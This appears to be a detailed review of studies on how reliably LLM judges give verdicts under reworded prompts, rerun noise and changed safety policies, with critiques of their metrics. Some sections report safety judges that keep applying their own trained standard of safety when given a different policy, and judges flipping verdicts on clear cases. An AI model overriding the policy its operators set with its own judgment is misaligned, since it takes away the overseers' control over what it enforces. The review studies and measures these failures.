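When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries for coherence, its reruns agreed 99.8% of the time. Under the second wording, it changed its rating of 52 of the 250 summaries, which leaves 79.2% agreement. $\Delta\text{JSS}$ is therefore 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, and almost none of the changed ratings were noise.

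The researchers tested 25 judges this way, all but one at temperature zero. The table gives the average loss of agreement across judges, after subtracting the loss seen in reruns alone.

| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Loss of agreement | Standard error, clustered by vendor | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | 0.026 | yes |
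| Factuality | whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 | 0.012 | yes |
| Preference | which of two responses is better | 130 | 0.045 | 0.012 | not established |
| Relevance | which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 0.034 | 0.010 | not established |

These figures come from the current version of JudgeSense. The withdrawn version used 75 hardcoded items and always put the correct candidate first, so its numbers aren't comparable.

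The last two columns correct for double counting. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may all have the same sensitivity, and counting it seven times would exaggerate the evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat the vendor as the independent unit and test whether each loss is reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest difference they think matters in practice. Coherence and factuality pass, preference narrowly fails, and relevance fails by a wide margin. All four tasks would have passed if every judge had been treated as independent. They chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, which weakens the test somewhat, but coherence would also pass at 0.05.

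Much of the coherence result is due to the five-point scale. A judge has more ways to change its answer with five options than with two, and most of the changes were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still more than the loss of 0.057 for factuality, but no longer three times as much.

The results also assume that the paired templates mean the same thing. The researchers used a program to check that both templates in each pair call for the same labels in the same direction, but no independent reader confirmed that the pairs are equivalent. They published all twenty templates, so readers can check for themselves. None of the judges is an OpenAI model.

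### How noise can hide the effect of a rewording

A large loss of agreement is good evidence that the wording affects the verdicts, but a small loss is harder to interpret because subtracting the judge's own noise can make a noisy judge look stable.

Take one case with two possible verdicts. Let $p$ be the probability of "violation" under the first wording and $q$ the probability under the second. If runs are independent, two runs of the first wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from this last one leaves

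$$\text{excess} = (p - q)^2$$

Noise pulls $p$ and $q$ closer together, and squaring shrinks the small gap between them further. For example, the bank's reply about people her age had a margin of 0.3, and the exception-first framing lowered the judge's lean by 0.5. Here is how the excess changes if we keep both numbers fixed and only add noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Rerun noise | Flips between the two framings | Excess |
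|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.25 | 27% | 72% | 45 points |
| 0.5 | 42% | 57% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |

The rewording shifts the judge by the same amount in every row. By the last row, the judge is close to guessing, and its excess flip rate is almost zero.

In JudgeSense, Llama 3.1 8B always agreed with itself on reruns when rating coherence, but it agreed across wordings only 66.8% of the time, a loss ($\Delta\text{JSS}$) of 0.332. One DeepSeek V4 Flash judge agreed across wordings slightly less often, 62.8% of the time, but it agreed with itself on reruns only 63.0% of the time, so its loss was 0.002. Someone choosing between them by $\Delta\text{JSS}$ alone would pick the DeepSeek judge, even though it changed more than a third of its ratings when the wording stayed the same.

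Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report, but don't interpret, results where agreement on reruns falls below 0.90. This excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task from interpretation. The rule affects the measured coherence loss, since agreement on reruns is part of that measure. Without the rule, the loss would be 0.158 instead of 0.181, though the overall conclusions would hold.

The software around a judge can also make the effect of wording look misleadingly small. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through an agent harness that sent items in batches of fifty and offered no temperature setting, its agreement on reruns for coherence dropped from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings dropped from 0.792 to 0.560. The gap between the two, which measures the loss from rewording, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less reliable in both respects. A stability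 figure from direct calls to a model may therefore not apply to the same model inside a product.

The test against 0.02 is also more informative than a test against zero. By the formula, any two prompts that produce even slightly different probabilities have an excess above zero, so with enough data almost every rewording would show a "significant" effect in a test against zero.

### Stable scores, unstable verdicts

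Rerun noise is easy to miss in a benchmark's overall score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares one model's answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers three times on the same day, with the default instructions and at temperature zero. The scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs.

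The score barely moved because the changes in verdicts mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. This may be tolerable when comparing two models, but it is much worse when individual verdicts are used to train a model or flag responses for a safety review. Even the small changes in score would have affected a leaderboard, where the three runs would have ranked the model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

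Most flips were on near-ties, as the margin model predicts. Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome for 43.4% of prompts with a margin of zero, but only about 5% at the two largest margins. Yorke took the margins from a separate run, so this pattern doesn't simply come from sorting prompts by the same noise that flipped their outcomes.

The study also varied the instructions and reran every version.

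| Change to the default instructions | Outcomes changed | Average rerun noise of the two setups | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
| Make accuracy the main criterion | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Return only the verdict, without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

Each of these versions changes more than the wording. The accuracy version changes what the judge should value, the verdict-only version also drops several other instructions, and the coding description is false for the 247 mathematics prompts. The table still shows how raw flip rates can mislead. Without the reruns, a researcher would have reported that changing the criteria altered 26.9% of outcomes, when about three quarters of that would be expected from noise.

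The verdict-only setup shows why both wordings need reruns. GPT-4.1 changed 5.6% of its outcomes on a rerun when it gave no reasoning, against 21.2% with the default instructions. The excess would be 20.5 points after subtracting the default's noise alone, but 36.0 after subtracting the verdict-only noise alone. Yorke averages the two, which matches the formula above.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

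*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from crude scoring. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Many benchmarks score answers by searching for an exact string. Others use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. Under exact matching, a model that writes "the second option" where the program expects "B" loses the point despite being right, and a new template may change which form it uses. When an LLM judge scored the answers instead, the models' performance varied much less across templates and their rankings were stable.

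Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this compares ways of scoring a model, whereas JudgeSense tests the scorer. If a judge replaces a crude matching program, someone still has to measure how sensitive the judge is to its own instructions. This seems right. Stable performance and rankings are also averages, and Yorke's reruns show that an average can stay stable while a fifth of the verdicts change.

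They also say that crude matching can't have inflated their estimate, because their judges choose from a small, fixed set of labels and their program reads the answers strictly. This is less convincing, since strict reading is itself a kind of rigid matching. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. On the relevance task, the program couldn't read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers under one wording of each item and 12.2% under the other, so a large part of that judge's measured loss of 0.158 reflects the format of its answers. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat the result as evidence about wording. Most of the other judges gave very few unreadable answers, so the same problem can't explain much of the losses on coherence and factuality.

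## Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning, and changing it on purpose

JudgeSense reworded one-line questions about a text. A safety policy has more parts that a rewrite can alter, such as its exceptions, how serious something must be to count as a breach, and the default for doubtful cases. Weng and colleagues rewrote a whole policy, sometimes keeping its meaning and sometimes changing it on purpose.

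The deliberate changes are a necessary control, because a judge that ignored the policy and decided every case by its own idea of safety would look perfectly stable under equivalent rewrites.

### Making and certifying the rewrites

The base policy has the six grounds for "unsafe" described earlier. GPT-5.4-thinking, which was not one of the judges, rewrote it in five ways. The table shows what each rewrite does to the sample clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

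| Rewrite | The clause afterwards | Meant to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | yes |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | yes |
| Moved exceptions | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." A second sentence makes any other sharing a violation. | yes |
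| Weaker "should" | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | no |
| Safe-first order | "The agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing." A second sentence calls unverified sharing unsafe. | no |

Moving the exceptions is the same kind of change as the bank's exception-first framing. Weng and colleagues don't count the safe-first order as equivalent, though it looks just as harmless. Their reason is that opening a policy with what is safe can make a different verdict more likely when there is little evidence.

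Three annotators then compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to preserve the meaning, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the model redid the rest until they passed. Only 30% of the rewrites with a weaker "should" or a safe-first order kept all six dimensions, so the annotators weren't approving everything.

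This check is much stricter than JudgeSense's, but it leaves some doubt. The annotators rated 500 pairs, but three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 cases would make 1,500, and the paper doesn't explain how 500 ratings cover them all. It's also debatable whether the sample clauses mean the same thing. Consent isn't quite the same as authorization, and a clause that calls authorized sharing "acceptable" grants a permission that the original never stated.

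### What the judges did

The 500 cases came from ASSEBench (300) and R-Judge (200). GPT-5.4-mini judged all of them, and the other judges evaluated between 200 and 300 each. At temperature zero, every judge evaluated each of its cases three times under the base policy, to measure rerun noise, and once under each rewrite.

For the threshold shift, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy on the same six grounds and ran both on 200 ASSEBench cases. The strict policy uses phrases like "must not" and "no exceptions" and tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly" and tells the judge to lean toward "safe" on borderline cases.

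In this table, the columns for equivalent rewrites give excess flips, with rerun noise already subtracted. The last column gives raw flips.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All equivalent rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
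| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The top four are small, cheap models of the kind companies run as judges in bulk. Equivalent rewrites changed 1.1% to 7.6% of their verdicts beyond rerun noise, and only GPT-5.4-mini's figure is too small to distinguish from zero. For GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, equivalent rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

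Of the equivalent rewrites, moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1% as the maximum for any equivalent rewrite, but their figure for Gemini 3 Flash under changed syntax is 10.4%. Before the experiment, they set 5% as the smallest excess that would matter in practice, and only Gemini's pooled figure, 7.6%, is above it. That figure leaves out Gemini's many unreadable answers. Counting every unreadable answer to a rewritten policy as a flip would raise it to 26.6%.

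The researchers later repeated the experiment, ran it on a third benchmark (ATBench), and ran it with a second base policy built from ASSEBench's own risk categories. These are the pooled excess flips under equivalent rewrites in each version, again excluding Gemini's unreadable answers.

| Judge | Main experiment | Later repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 1.9% | −0.9% | 6.1% |
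| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The sixteen figures average about 3%, which is a better estimate of the typical effect than the headline maximum. The ranking of the judges is not stable. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive judge under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second, and Gemini's excess more than halved in the repeat, possibly because Google had updated the model in the meantime. DeepSeek's sensitivity to moved exceptions is the most dependable finding, at 9.1%, 9.5%, 4.1% and 7.2% in the four versions. To know how stable a judge is, users would have to test it on their own policy and test it again after an update.

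When the researchers added version numbers and review notes that had no bearing on the policy's rules, the small judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts, before any correction for noise. Of the 43 verdicts that changed, 35 went from safe to unsafe. The added text may have made the policy look stricter.

### Two effects of very different size

Weng and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion, as stated, that judges respond to meaningful shifts and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. After subtracting rerun noise, the threshold shift changed between 31% and 66% of the small judges' verdicts, roughly 4 times the pooled effect of equivalent rewrites for Gemini and 50 times for GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 398 verdicts that flipped under the threshold shift, 397 went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a policy is relaxed, while equivalent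 rewrites pushed verdicts both ways.

A narrower version of the claim holds. For all four small judges, moving an exception had a larger effect on the verdicts than weakening "must not" to "should avoid", even though only the weakening should have had any effect.

The threshold test also doesn't show whether the judges changed the right verdicts. People labelled every ASSEBench case twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. In the study, a case is clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. When the policy went from strict to lenient, the four small judges flipped on 30% to 68% of the clear cases, even though the human label stayed the same. In each of those flips, one of the judge's two verdicts contradicts the human label.

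The policies may explain some of this, since the experiment's strict policy may be harsher than the strict standard the labellers used. But the study's measure of success can't detect overreaction, because it is only the share of flips in the expected direction. A judge that called every case unsafe under the strict policy and every case safe under the lenient one would get a perfect 1.00.

### Flips on clear cases

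Equivalent rewrites disturbed clear cases about as much as ambiguous ones, which suggests that flips are not a sign of ambiguity. The excess flip rate was 2.7% on clear cases and 3.8% on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. The effect on clear cases alone was statistically significant for every small judge.

The problem is worse in practice because only about 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous, and Weng and colleagues deliberately oversampled that part. If Claude's flip rates on clear and ambiguous cases held across the benchmark's natural mix, about 88% of the flips caused by wording would fall on clear cases. Sending every such flip to the policy's writers as evidence of an unclear rule would therefore waste time in most cases.

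In one case, an agent republished public-health material from a website. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek agreed in all three reruns and under the syntax rewrite, but returned "unsafe" when the policy was rewritten with synonyms and when its exceptions were moved. Its written reason was that the agent hadn't verified permission to use copyrighted text. The researchers suggest that surface cues in the policy determine which interpretation the judge applies. That is plausible for this example, but they inferred it from the judge's written reasons, which may not describe what produced the verdict.

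They describe another clear case, in which an agent correctly refuses an illegal request. The judge returned "unsafe" every time under the base policy and "safe" once the exception moved to the front. They present this as a measurement failure, which it is, but by their account the consistent "unsafe" verdict was wrong and the rewrite corrected it.

These results are consistent with the margin model, because each judge has its own margin on a given case. For every pair of judges, fewer than 20% of the cases that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both. If the policy were ambiguous, several judges would presumably flip on the same cases. The low overlap fits the idea that each judge has its own near-threshold cases, but doesn't prove it, because random noise also lowers the overlap.

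Ambiguous cases flipped more often than clear ones under the threshold shift, by 3 to 20 percentage points. This is nearly true by definition, since a case counts as ambiguous when its strict and lenient labels differ.

In the study's main result for this test, 18% to 43% of all flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because moving an exception may draw attention to an obligation. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%. The larger problem is that the share of unreasonable flips also depends on how many of the judged cases were clear. Two thirds of the ASSEBench cases that Claude and DeepSeek judged were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so 40% of flips would be unreasonable if they were scattered at random. The actual shares were 31% for Claude and 43% for DeepSeek.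 Only half of the cases GPT-5.4-mini judged were clear, so its random figure is 30%, and its actual share was 18%. Part of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek therefore comes from which cases they judged.

### The larger judge's "unreasonable" flips

All of GPT-5.6-sol's flips under equivalent rewrites could be rerun noise. The judge changed about 5.5% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded and 6.3% when nothing changed, so it had no excess flips. Weng and colleagues take the fact that 31% of its flips were on clear cases as evidence that a more capable judge still fails the test. Noise is a simpler explanation, because the 31% is a share of raw flips with no noise subtracted, and it is below the 40% that random scatter would give on this mix of cases.

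The researchers appear to have compared each verdict under a rewrite with the majority of the three reruns, which is steadier than a single run. This probably explains the negative excess, because comparing one run under each wording can't give an excess below zero in expectation, as the formula in the previous section shows. Suppose a judge returns "unsafe" on a case 80% of the time under every wording. Two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only 26% of the time, so the excess is −6 points even though the wording has no effect. If a fifth of the cases were like this and the rest never varied, the rerun noise would be 6.4% and the excess about −1.2%, close to what GPT-5.6-sol showed. The same bias would make the excess flip rates of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the other two noisy judges, slightly too low.

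This is good news about one large model on one policy. It doesn't establish that larger judges in general are immune to rewording.

### What drives the Policy Invariance Score

The study combines its three tests into a Policy Invariance Score, which it would have benchmarks publish on a "Judge Card" for each judge:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 5\,(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U)\big)$$

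Here $\Delta$ is the pooled excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites (or zero if it is negative), $R$ is the share of threshold flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of all flips that were "unreasonable". For GPT-5.6-sol, $\Delta$ counts as 0, $R$ is 1 and $U$ is 0.31:

$$\text{PIS} = 1 - 5\,(0 + 0 + 0.3 \times 0.31) = 1 - 0.465 \approx 0.54$$

The study labels that score "fragile". The judge lost no points on the first two tests, so the whole deduction comes from flips that may well be noise. Flips also account for most of the other judges' deductions.

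| Judge | Lost to excess flips | Lost to wrong direction | Lost to "unreasonable" share | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

All of DeepSeek's excess flips together lower its score by 0.07 points, although Weng and colleagues write that its sensitivity to moved exceptions "alone consumes most of its score". Moved exceptions also add to its "unreasonable" share, which lowers the score far more.

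Because this term uses a share, it can favor a less stable judge. If a judge changed only one verdict in the whole experiment, on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite, its "unreasonable" share would be 100% and its score would be zero. A judge that constantly changed its verdicts on every kind of case would score higher on this term.

The multiplier of 5 also exaggerates the differences. The researchers chose it so that the worst result, Gemini's with every unreadable answer counted as a flip, would be near zero. This gives GPT-5.4-mini a score of 0.70 and Gemini 0.03, which they describe as a more than 20-fold difference. Without the multiplier, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.80. The excess flip rate and the threshold flips, which the study reports separately, are more informative than the combined score.

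### Judges that keep to their own policy

The opposite failure is a judge whose verdicts stay the same when the policy changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for this failure, including three trained specifically to grade safety. The base policy sorts a user's request into one of five categories, such as self-harm or sexual content, and classifies severe requests as unsafe. Neutral information about a sensitive subject is safe.

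One variant of the policy makes anything about self-harm safe and anything about sex unsafe. Another makes every mention of a listed category unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. Human annotators had recorded the category and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any variant and count how many verdicts should change. Weng and colleagues did not have that count. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, and on average about 5% did. The 5% includes any verdicts that would have changed on a rerun with the same policy, so the judges may have responded even less to the new wording than it suggests.

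Deleting the policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy under the base policy. The judges had evidently learned a similar standard in training, and Alloula and colleagues argue that the judges applied it whatever the prompt contained. If so, a judge can agree well with human labels on an ordinary benchmark because the benchmark's policy resembles the one it learned.

To check whether the judges were just bad at following instructions, the researchers gave them an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports are unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless topics. The researchers then applied the policy to the multilingual requests, none of which mention sport, so every verdict should have been "safe". Most judges managed this too, but the Claude models and two others kept flagging harmful requests and got more than 15% wrong. So most judges can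 apply an unfamiliar rule and have trouble mainly when it conflicts with what they learned about safety.

Another experiment removed the idea of safety by asking judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same criteria as the original prompt. When those criteria were changed, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as they had with the original wording. A likely explanation is that the word "unsafe" triggers a trained response that numbered categories don't. The layout may also account for some of the increase, because the new prompt spelled out a separate rule for each topic, while the original defined severity levels and left the judge to combine them. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but in one of the other two it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

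The researchers also tried three neutral rewordings of the base prompt and found that most judges' accuracy barely changed. They take this as a sign that the judges are robust to style. But accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts flip, so this is weaker evidence than a count of flips would be.

### Reversed criteria on HealthBench

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when a criterion is reversed, as it should. They used HealthBench, in which clinicians wrote criteria for each medical conversation. A small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations to require the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the same response under both versions. Its verdict reversed for 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

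How strongly these figures count against the judges depends on how good the reversals were. The researchers inspected the reversals by hand but don't report how many they rejected or whether two people agreed. This matters because a criterion can have an opposite that isn't its strict negation. Suppose the original requires the response to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to recommend against seeing one. A response that never mentions doctors fails both, so a judge that returns "violated" twice is right.

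The results fit that pattern. Nearly all the verdicts that didn't reverse were "violated" both times. These made up 82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama, while "satisfied" both times made up only 0.8% and 3.1%. A judge strongly inclined to answer "violated" would produce the same numbers, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The model settings list a temperature of 1.0 with no reruns, so some of the reversals may be noise.

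A companion experiment suggests that the judge was weak. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. Coin flips would give 25% for each. Either the judge was not much better than chance, or many of the responses didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. The study is reasonable evidence against using this 7-billion-parameter model as a judge, but it tells us little about judges in general.

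### Why some judges follow the policy and others don't

A new policy changed up to 71% of verdicts in one study and 5% in another. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers asked the judges to do. The strict and lenient policies are opposite extremes, and each specifies a default for doubtful cases. In the margin model, switching between them shifts the lean on every case by a large amount in the same direction. Alloula and colleagues compared an ordinary policy with a variant, and some of their changes contradicted the judges' training on a particular subject. If a judge has a large margin toward "safe" on a neutral question about sex, changing one line of the policy may not overcome it.

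The cases also differ. Models have probably learned a less settled verdict on a long record of an agent handling files and accounts than on a request about suicide or hate speech, so the written policy can influence the verdict more. The right amount of change differs between the studies too. Five percent is too little when 15% should have changed, but 71% may be too much, given how many clear cases flipped.

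The choice of judge explains some of the rest. Of the five judges Weng and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded least to the threshold shift. In the other study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least responsive judges and GPT-5.2 was among the most. This evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and tasks. The HealthBench judge was far smaller and older than most of these judges, so its failures may have little to do with a trained idea of safety.

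Paraphrases alone won't expose a judge that keeps to its own policy, but a threshold shift with known right answers can.

### How much of a verdict the rubric explains

One can also look for this failure without changing the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a measure called *schematic adherence*, for rubrics in which the judge scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the rubric, the criterion scores should predict it. For judgment $i$ with scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ and overall verdict $o_i$, they fit

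$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

and calculate $R^2$, the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores account for. They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way, and keep the higher $R^2$.

They applied it to Arena-Hard Auto with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, or 71% with it. All of these models are now old.

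A judge can follow the rubric and still get a low score. The instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject, so a judge could properly give correctness more weight on a mathematics question and style more weight on a poem. A regression with one fixed set of weights would count that as unexplained variation. A high score also doesn't prove that the rubric produced the verdict. The judge writes the criterion scores and the verdict in the same response, so they can match each other even if they don't match the text being graded.

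## Asking the opposite question, changing the tone and relabelling the scale

A judge's prompt also contains a question and a set of permitted answers, both of which can change while the policy stays the same. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reversing the question by asking 14 judges whether a text had some property and, separately, whether it lacked that property. A consistent judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

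### Fourteen judges and two opposite questions

The experiment covered four tasks. In jailbreak detection, the judge reads a chatbot's response to someone trying to get forbidden help.

| Task | Cases | First question, in short | Opposite question, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance toward the forbidden goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
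| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

Each judge wrote a one-sentence reason and then "yes" or "no", at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Every judge contradicted itself on some cases. Averaged over the four tasks, the contradiction rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5, and between 7% and 8% for GPT-4o, o4-mini and the largest Llama and Qwen models. It was 66% for Llama 3.2 1B and 60% for Qwen 2.5 3B, both worse than the 50% that coin flips would give. Bigger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity cases, against 5.7% for the 7B version.

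Hwang and colleagues measured rerun noise for only one of the 14 judges, GPT-5-mini. When it received identical prompts three times, its answers disagreed on 0.8% of cases. Reversing the question produced about 5 percentage points more disagreement than that.

### How a lean toward "yes" produces a contradiction

In one case, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a response to someone who wanted to develop a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It answered "yes" when asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, because the response outlined specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic and had no concrete steps. GPT-5 therefore judged the same response to be a violation under the first wording but not under the second.

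This can happen in the margin model if we add a constant tendency $a$ to answer "yes". For a case with margin $m$, the lean toward "yes" is then $m + a$ on the first question and $-m + a$ on the opposite one. Here are the bank's three replies again, with $a = 0.5$ and no random noise.

| Reply | Margin $m$ | "Does it break the policy?" | "Does it not break the policy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put all of it into bank shares before Friday." | 2.0 | 2.5, yes | −1.5, no |
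| "Many people your age put money they won't need for years into a low-cost index fund." | 0.3 | 0.8, yes | 0.2, yes |
| "An index fund can suit savers who have ten years to wait." | −0.2 | 0.3, yes | 0.7, yes |

The judge contradicts itself whenever the margin is smaller in size than the tendency to say "yes". With $a = -0.5$, it would answer "no" to both questions about the same two replies. Rerunning either question alone would never reveal the contradiction.

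Let $p_{YY}$ be the share of cases with "yes" to both questions and $p_{NN}$ the share with "no" to both. Hwang and colleagues' inconsistency rate is $p_{YY} + p_{NN}$. They also report how far the overall share of "yes" answers is from one half, which works out as

$$\text{lean} = \frac{p_{YY} - p_{NN}}{2}$$

because every consistent pair contains exactly one "yes". The measure therefore doesn't depend on how many of the texts are toxic or truthful. Combining the two published figures separates the two kinds of contradiction. The middle columns below are estimates on that basis, with each task weighted by its number of cases.

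| Judge | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.7% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.9% | 3.6% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 4.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 1.8% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.3% | 0.9% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.2% | 47.6% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9% | 31.5% | +0.2 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that Llama models tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, OpenAI's models tend to reject it, and Qwen models vary. All four Llama judges and all four OpenAI judges lean in the direction this conclusion predicts, but most of the leans are small. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no lean yet contradicts itself on most cases, so a judge with a lean near zero can still be inconsistent.

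Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that models lean toward "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. He gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree?", "Do you disagree?" and a neutral choice between two options. For "Do you disagree?", he compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had picked the second option in the neutral form. But "no" here means the model agrees, which corresponds to the first option. Llama 3.1 8B had picked the first option 2,915 times, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,915 times. It answered "no" only 1,390 times.

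If we instead add up Braun's counts for "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", we find that two Llama models, a Mistral and a Gemma answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. This supports Hwang and colleagues' finding about Llama and is compatible with a slight lean toward "no" in GPT-4o.

The answer format also affected GPT-4o's verdicts. It picked the second of two options 1,265 times, but gave the equivalent "no" 2,145 times when the question was a plain yes/no, so at least 880 answers (26%) must have changed. The models ran at a temperature of 1, but random noise is unlikely to shift so many answers in the same direction.

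### When the opposite question isn't an exact opposite

"Fine" and "problematic" aren't strict opposites, since a curt but accurate reply may be neither. Some of the reversed HealthBench criteria aren't strict opposites of the originals either. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that when two wordings can legitimately be read differently, different answers aren't evidence of failure. Hwang and colleagues use "fine" and "problematic" to introduce the idea of framing, but their experiment uses closer opposites.

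The experiment's pairs are not equally exact opposites. "Truthful" and "not truthful" are strict opposites. "Non-toxic" is a little looser, because some readers would reserve it for harmless text and call mild rudeness neither toxic nor non-toxic. "Avoid", used in the jailbreak pair, is the loosest, since it can suggest withholding something rather than just not providing it. Three of the four OpenAI judges were least consistent on the jailbreak pair, contradicting themselves on 10% to 12% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% on toxicity.

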